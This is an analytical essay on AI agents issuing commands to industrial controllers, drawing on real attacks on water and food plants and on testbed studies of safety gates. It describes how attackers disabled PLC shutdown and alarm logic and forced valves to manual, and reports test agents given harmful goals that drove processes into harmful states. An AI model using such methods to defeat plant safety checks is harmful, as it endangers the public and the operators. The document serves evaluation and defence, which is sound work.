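An operator in Braham, Minnesota, found one Monday morning that the treatment plant's pump wasn't working, according to *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (McLaughlin, 2026). Staff isolated the system, restored a backup and had the plant running again in 90 minutes. Residents did not notice, because the water tower normally holds two days' supply (ASIS International's *OT Experts Call For More Controls*). In Plymouth, also in Minnesota, officials found compromised PLCs at two water towers and 14 sewer lift stations. They disconnected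 the devices from the mobile network and ran the sites by hand.

The PLCs apparently treated these changes as valid. The attackers were able to turn on password protection, which suggests that it had been off on some devices. If so, those devices accepted changes from anyone who could connect. Range checks and interlocks did not help because they monitor levels and pressures, not network addresses. Spare water in a tower and people who could work the pumps manually limited the damage.

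The remedies recommended by the FBI and EPA include leaving each controller's key switch in the "run" position, which blocks changes to its program, configuration and firmware. Like the "local" switch on a motor, the key switch records an intent that the device can enforce, in this case that nobody should be reprogramming it now. An agent could presumably still change a setpoint, though, because setpoints are ordinary operating data.

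Nobody has publicly attributed these attacks to AI. The FBI and EPA do not name an attacker or mention AI, although two groups linked to Iran claimed the Minnesota attack, according to Mondaq's *Rising Cyberattacks On U.S. Water Infrastructure*. An attack that put a British gas-turbine plant out of action for four days had also not been publicly attributed to AI as of October, according to Help Net Security. These cases are still evidence about the controllers, regardless of who or what sent the commands.

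### Attackers who removed the checks first

Attackers in a related campaign went further than locking people out. The FBI and CISA advisory *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026, updated in July) describes how they connected to exposed PLCs with the manufacturers' programming software. At one organisation, they loaded a modified program that kept the ordinary functions but overrode the instructions that held the process within safe limits. The agencies also found that changes to controller programs had disabled shutdown and alarm logic, so equipment could enter an unsafe state without alerting anyone. The attackers also altered the data on operators' screens. Booz Allen's model had only inferred that it could do this.

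In the tests by D'Agati and colleagues, a check in the controller's own program was the only one that always kept a paused line from starting. But anyone who can rewrite that program can delete the check. An operator's agent normally needs to change only setpoints, so a plant has good reason to deny it access to programming software, including any on an engineer's laptop.

The clearest physical damage from accepted commands in 2026 occurred at an Israeli food producer. According to Help Net Security, an intruder switched refrigeration valves from automatic to manual and held them open. Liquid carbon dioxide flooded and destroyed the compressors, and engineers spent most of a week rebuilding the system.

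Switching to manual mattered because it stopped the control loop from correcting the change. In laboratory tests on real PLCs, ordinary feedback control often undid an attacker's change within seconds, but a valve in manual stays where the last command put it. Operators have good reasons to use manual mode, so a plant can't simply forbid it, but it would be sensible to require human approval before an agent switches to manual.

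Help Net Security argues that such damage is rare because few attackers know enough about the machinery. Sending a write command is easy, but this intruder also had to know which valves would send liquid into a compressor. Attackers' lack of knowledge doesn't protect a plant from its operator's own agent, which would have the plant's manuals and permission to use the valves. An agent could open the wrong valve without knowing or intending the consequences.

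### No known case of an operator's own agent

None of these incidents involved an agent that was working for the plant's operator and misunderstood a request. The search described above found no such case at a working plant either, but it didn't cover AI incident databases or regulators' event files. In the closest known accident, Forescout's researchers disabled a test PLC with Claude's help while developing an attack.

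The lack of reports would mean more if many such agents were in service. If an agent sends *n* independent commands and none is unintended, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. A clean record of 1,000 commands would be compatible with a rate of 0.3%, or six unintended commands in a shift of 2,000. No plant has published a record of even 1,000 commands. The formula also assumes that somebody noticed every unintended command.

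Many small mistakes would go unnoticed, and an operator who did notice one would probably correct the level and carry on. Even serious events can take a long time to appear in national figures. SecureWorld describes months of scattered state and agency reports before CISA gave its first count of the attacks on water systems, and some of those attacks had stopped pumps.

Reporting rules are also poorly suited to this kind of error. According to Mondaq, US water utilities have duties under the Safe Drinking Water Act, and regulators expected to finish rules under a second law, on reporting cyber incidents, in September 2026. But an agent that uses its own valid login to lower the water level in the wrong tank has arguably not caused a cyber incident. CISA asks utilities for an incident's time, place, type of activity, number of people affected, type of equipment and who is reporting it, but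 not whether an AI sent the command or what the operator had requested.

Investigators would often struggle to tell whether an AI agent's command matched what the operator intended, because the plant's log may show only that the operator changed a setpoint. To find a mismatch, someone has to compare that entry with the operator's original conversation with the agent, which may be stored in a different system or may no longer exist. Without that conversation, investigators would most likely label the event operator error.

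## How far testbed results carry over to working plants

No plant has published how often an AI agent's commands depart from what its operators meant, so any estimate has to start from testbed tests. Researchers designed these tests to answer different questions, and the table compares ten of them on the points that matter most for a working plant.

| Study | Source of commands | Plant | What decided that a command or its result was wrong | Did the checker use the same model? | Did time run during decisions? | Record of intent |
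|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xavier and colleagues | Fixed script | Simulated devices | Replies expected in advance | No plant model | Yes | None |
| Hofmann and colleagues | Language models | Real PLC, no machine | Final values, compared with the written command | No checker | Yes, but no process was running | The written command |
| Gopali and colleagues | Language model | Recorded water-plant data | Forecast of the tank level | Yes | No | A fixed goal |
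| Zhou and colleagues, PLCBench | Language models | Real PLCs, simulated processes | Fixed rules applied to process data | No checker beyond the PLC | Yes | Only the harmful goal |
| Rafy | Random program | Simulated grid | Grid model | Yes, except in the tests with wrong data | No | None |
| Xia | Scripts and language models | Simulated grid | A hidden "true" grid | No | No | None |
| Vyas and Mercangöz | Language models | Simulated chemical plant | Plant stops in the simulator | Yes, for the checks that predict effects | No, the clock paused | None |
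| D'Agati and colleagues | Prepared records | Software controllers | Plant changes planned before each run | No, the gate had a delayed copy of the state | Yes | Conditions only |
| Joo and Kim | Language models | Physical air-handling plant | Chamber readings, for the run as a whole | No plant model | Yes | The goal of the run |
| Penkov and colleagues | Language model | Physical coating machine | X-ray and thickness measurements | No | Yes | The target layers |

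No study in the table combines a language model, a running physical process, a separate check on each command and a request from an operator. Penkov and colleagues came closest. Their agent worked on a real machine towards a stated target, and its access rights prevented it from changing or choosing the measurements used to score it. But the target was a specification for a stack of thin layers, which leaves much less unstated than an operator's request does.

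### What a controlled test can establish

In PLCBench, agents caused a sustained harmful condition at least once in each of the 16 combinations of PLC and process. One success is enough to show that such a failure is possible, and successes in all 16 combinations show that the cause was not a flaw in one maker's controller.

A test can also establish which check stops a failure, but a result of zero failures may simply follow from the design. D'Agati and colleagues separate conformance tests, in which the design fixes the outcome, from measurements, which could have come out differently. They write that the zeros in their conformance tests "carry no discovery", although such a test can still expose a programming error. One conformance result was that no command started a paused conveyor when the controller itself checked the line's state. The length of the interval in which a gate missed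 a pause was a measurement. By this standard, Rafy's zero unsafe releases were also a conformance result.

D'Agati and colleagues also decided before each run which commands the gate should refuse, so they didn't rely on the gate's own verdicts to measure its success. They counted both the outdated commands it released and the good commands it blocked. A plant needs both figures because a gate that blocked everything would release no outdated commands but would also stop the good ones.

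Controlled tests work best when only one thing changes. Xia compared a voluntary gate with a mandatory one by giving the models prompts that differed in a single sentence, with the same cases and meter readings for both. The small difference in violations is therefore evidence about the effect of the rule itself. In OperAItor, by contrast, the version with repeated decisions also had a different diagnosis step and different feedback after a rejection, so Vyas and Mercangöz don't attribute the difference between the two versions to how often the agent acted.

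Findings about what information a gate receives carry over to a plant much better than percentages do. A gate that never receives the operator's request cannot compare a command with it, whether in a simulator or a plant. Percentages can change even within a testbed. On new cases from the same simulated feeder, Xia's gates rejected more safe requests than planned. Vyas and Mercangöz warn that a newer version of their simulator, with a different range for one steam valve and some setpoints, may produce different scores. A real plant differs from a simulator much more than those two versions differ from each other.

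### How many unintended commands a day

A plant manager would want to know how often an unintended command will reach the equipment. A simple estimate multiplies three numbers:

*unintended commands carried out per day = commands per day × share that are unintended × share of those that pass the gate*

Suppose an agent sends 200 commands a day.

| Share of commands that are unintended | Gate passes 30% of them | Gate passes all of them |
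|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.3 a day | 1 a day |
| 5% | 3 a day | 10 a day |

In the same plant with the same 30% gate, unintended commands rise from about two a week at the lower share to 21 a week at the higher share.

A plant can count its commands, and a testbed can measure what share of unsafe commands a gate lets through. It is harder to learn what share of a plant's commands are unsafe, because most of these studies set that rate by design. Rafy fixed one rate of unsafe commands for attacks and a much lower one for ordinary trials. Xia made safe and unsafe requests equally likely. In PLCBench, every agent had a harmful goal. These choices are sensible, since a test with very few unsafe commands would reveal little about a gate, but the resulting rates are not estimates of how often unsafe commands occur in working plants.

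Rafy's combined figure depends heavily on the share of trials that were attacks. Without a gate, 46.1% of the 1,000 commands were unsafe and would have gone through. If only 50 of the trials had been attacks, the same rates of unsafe commands in attack and non-attack trials would have given about 12%.

The Siemens experiment by Hofmann and colleagues comes closest to measuring the middle number. Between 2% and 10% of commands failed, depending on the model. But operators at a plant may word their commands more vaguely than the test did, or may mostly send easy requests.

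The last number is also less certain than it looks. Rafy and Xia measured how many unsafe commands their gates let through, but such gates would pass nearly every unintended command that is safe, which is why the table has a second column. OperAItor also allows four proposals per decision, and these retries raise the risk. If an agent keeps proposing unintended commands and each has an independent 30% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%.

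Field logs could supply the rate of unintended commands without a very large study. At 200 commands a day, a plant logs 1,000 in five days. A reviewer who knew what the operators had meant would find about five unintended commands at the lower rate of 0.5% and about 50 at the higher rate of 5%, a difference easily large enough to tell the two rates apart.

D'Agati and colleagues used the job-shop log to study one kind of unintended command, those that become obsolete because the plant changes before they are released. They replayed about 2,000 decisions against a month of the log. With a 30-minute delay between decision and release, 35 decisions (1.8%) were obsolete, and with a four-hour delay, 147 (7.4%) were. The changes in the plant were real, but the researchers chose the delays and no agent was working in the plant. They would not apply these rates to other plants.

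### Why harm is easier to label than intent

Harm usually shows up in a physical quantity with a known limit. Two people can check the recordings for whether a tank stayed above 85% for 30 seconds or a voltage exceeded 1.05, and they will get the same answer if they apply the same rule. The rule still needs careful wording. OperAItor, for example, counts a run as a plant stop if the simulator fails to solve its equations, though its records separate those cases from real trips.

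An operator's intent leaves no direct record. Asking the operator afterwards doesn't fully solve this, because someone who has seen a bad result may sincerely misremember what they wanted.

A study should therefore at least not use harm to judge whether a command matched the operator's intent. *PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested control programs that language models wrote for 100 invented tasks by running them against a simulated plant. It usefully reports task success and safety violations separately, which distinguishes a program that does the job dangerously from one that safely does nothing. Among programs that had passed a common format and input-output check, it also reports the share that failed the task or violated safety. This combined figure shows how much the check misses, but not which problem occurred. The benchmark also defines each task in full, which an operator's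 request does not.

### Recording the request, the meaning and the command

To measure intent, a study would need separate records of what the operator typed, what the operator meant and what the agent sent. A fourth record, of the outcome, would show whether harm occurred.

| Record | When to take it | Source | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | When the operator sends it | Conversation log | "Lower tank 1 to 60% before maintenance" |
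| Meaning | After the request, before the agent acts | A short form that the agent cannot read | Tank 1, 60%, only if the job goes ahead, normal pressure in the hilltop district |
| Command | When it leaves the last gateway | Network recording | 600 to the register for tank 1, at two o'clock |
| Outcome | Afterwards | Sensors the agent cannot alter | Tank 1 at 60%, district pressure normal |

Comparing the agent's command with what the operator meant shows whether the command was intended. The study can also compare the operator's request with what the operator meant, to see how much the request left out and avoid blaming the agent for missing information. If the crew cancels a job at noon, a command sent at two o'clock still matches the wording of the request but no longer matches what the operator wants. For delayed commands, the study would have to ask the operator again shortly before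 release.

A second operator could read only the request and fill in the same form. If the two forms differ on which tank's level to lower, the request was ambiguous, and the agent should probably have asked. The scoring should give credit for asking, which the Siemens experiment did not do.

Joo and Kim used a method that would help with the labels. Besides their live runs, they built nine tasks from their plant's records, in which agents had to interpret readings or diagnose past incidents. For each task, they listed in advance the correct findings and the "traps", which were plausible misjudgments of the data. A language model then scored the answers without being told which model had written them or what information that model had been given. A study of commands could also list likely misreadings of a request, such as tank 2 or a level of 6%, before any agent receives it.

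Operators who know they will have to explain their requests on the form may start to write them more clearly, which would make the agent look better than it is. The form will also miss any assumptions the operators have forgotten. Researchers could ask for the form on only a random sample of requests. They could also let operators object to side effects later, as long as those objections are labeled as hindsight.

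### What the Stormbreaker testbed could add

The U.S. Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) describes Stormbreaker, a testbed for language models and agents in power systems and other industrial settings. The department's cybersecurity and energy security office, CESER, developed it with Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and announced it in July. Stormbreaker extends an earlier testbed, Mjölnir, where users upload AI models and attack them to see how likely the models are to misbehave or leak data, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (2026).

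Ordinary benchmarks test different models on the same fixed set of problems, so only the model changes. An agent's behaviour also depends on its instructions, its tools and the system it works in. Stormbreaker has two methods for studying these effects.

A test of *configuration transfer* changes one or more of these parts and measures the effect. A utility could keep the same model, requests and simulated plant, rewrite only the description of the tool that writes to registers, and count how often the agent picks the wrong tank. A clearer description would be an easy fix if it removed most of the errors. Changing several parts at once would recreate the problem Vyas and Mercangöz had when comparing their two versions.

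*Limit discovery* makes a scenario harder until the model fails. The utility might start with a plain request for tank 1, then add a second tank with a similar name, then a condition, and finally a work order that contradicts the operator. The result shows where the agent begins to fail rather than how often it will fail, but it can help the utility estimate that frequency. If an agent becomes unreliable once a request has two conditions, the utility can check its records to see how many requests have two.

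The July announcement contains no test results. It describes uses such as finding out how well AI supports defensive tasks and how attackers could exploit it. Neither use requires a record of what an operator intended, so a utility that wanted to check commands against intent would probably have to add that record itself.

### Biases in both directions

Some features of these tests make failures look more common than they would be in working plants. Xia used requests close to the voltage limit and a well-informed attacker, and Rafy's program chose its unsafe commands from the worst available. In the OperAItor scenarios where an unattended plant would stop, each fault lasted at least ten minutes after the plant would have stopped, while a real repair might come sooner. Several studies also used small or old language models.

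Other features of the testbeds make failures look rarer than they would be in a working plant. A digital twin that copies the simulated plant exactly has no modelling error, and pausing the simulation clock removes time pressure. Xia's smart meters responded without delay, and the simulated feeder was always in a steady state. None of the ten studies included a tired operator approving commands at the end of a night shift.

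The tests also leave out unusual plant states, sometimes for good methodological reasons. When Rafy tested the gate with line ratings that were 20% too high, 159 of the 1,000 trials began with the grid already overloaded. Rafy excluded them because those grids were unsafe before any command, and the aim was to measure errors in the gate's decisions. But an operator might want help with an overloaded grid. Xia's requests close to the limit all came from the part of the feeder beyond one voltage regulator, so the results may not hold even for the rest of that feeder.

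There is no reason to expect the two biases to cancel out. The first is easier to correct, because a plant can reweight the results to match its own operation. With the trial step, Xia's gate rejected 22% of safe requests near the limit. If only 5% of a utility's safe requests were that close and the gate accepted all the others, it would reject about 1% of safe requests overall. Reweighting can't correct the second bias, because there are no results for situations the tests left out.

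A test that finds no violations can be weaker evidence than it seems. Xia found none when giving the Claude models 174 unsafe requests, but that result is compatible with a true violation rate of up to 2.1%. The 174 requests were also only 29 different ones, each given to three models under two versions of the attack. More varied requests might have produced a failure.

### Moving from a simulator to a site in stages

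Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, explain why more testing alone will not close this gap. Confidence in a system rests on a claim about the system in use, evidence gathered under test conditions, and an argument for why that evidence supports the claim. After reviewing 240 documented testing practices, they conclude that agents mainly weaken the argument. For instance, an agent that remembers earlier sessions is no longer quite the system that was tested, even if nobody has updated it.

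Richard and colleagues write about military command, but their advice also applies to a plant. Narrow claims are much easier to support than broad ones. After testing, a water utility could reasonably claim that its gate blocks every write to a register outside an approved list, but it could not use the same tests to claim that its agent does what operators want. Richard and colleagues add that some evidence can come only from service, and that test evidence should have an expiry date. For an agent, a new model version or a new tool would be an obvious reason to test again.

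Sandia Lab News reports that a team at Sandia, a US national laboratory, moved AI-driven voltage control from computer simulation to a laboratory with real grid hardware, and then to demonstrations at two sites in Lubbock, Texas. An agent that takes requests from operators could follow the same route. At each stage, the team would record what operators meant as well as what the equipment did, and compare the share of unintended commands with that of the previous stage. A person would still enter every command by hand at the first site, so if the share rose sharply there, the team would learn that the laboratory's test requests had been too easy before the agent could send commands itself.
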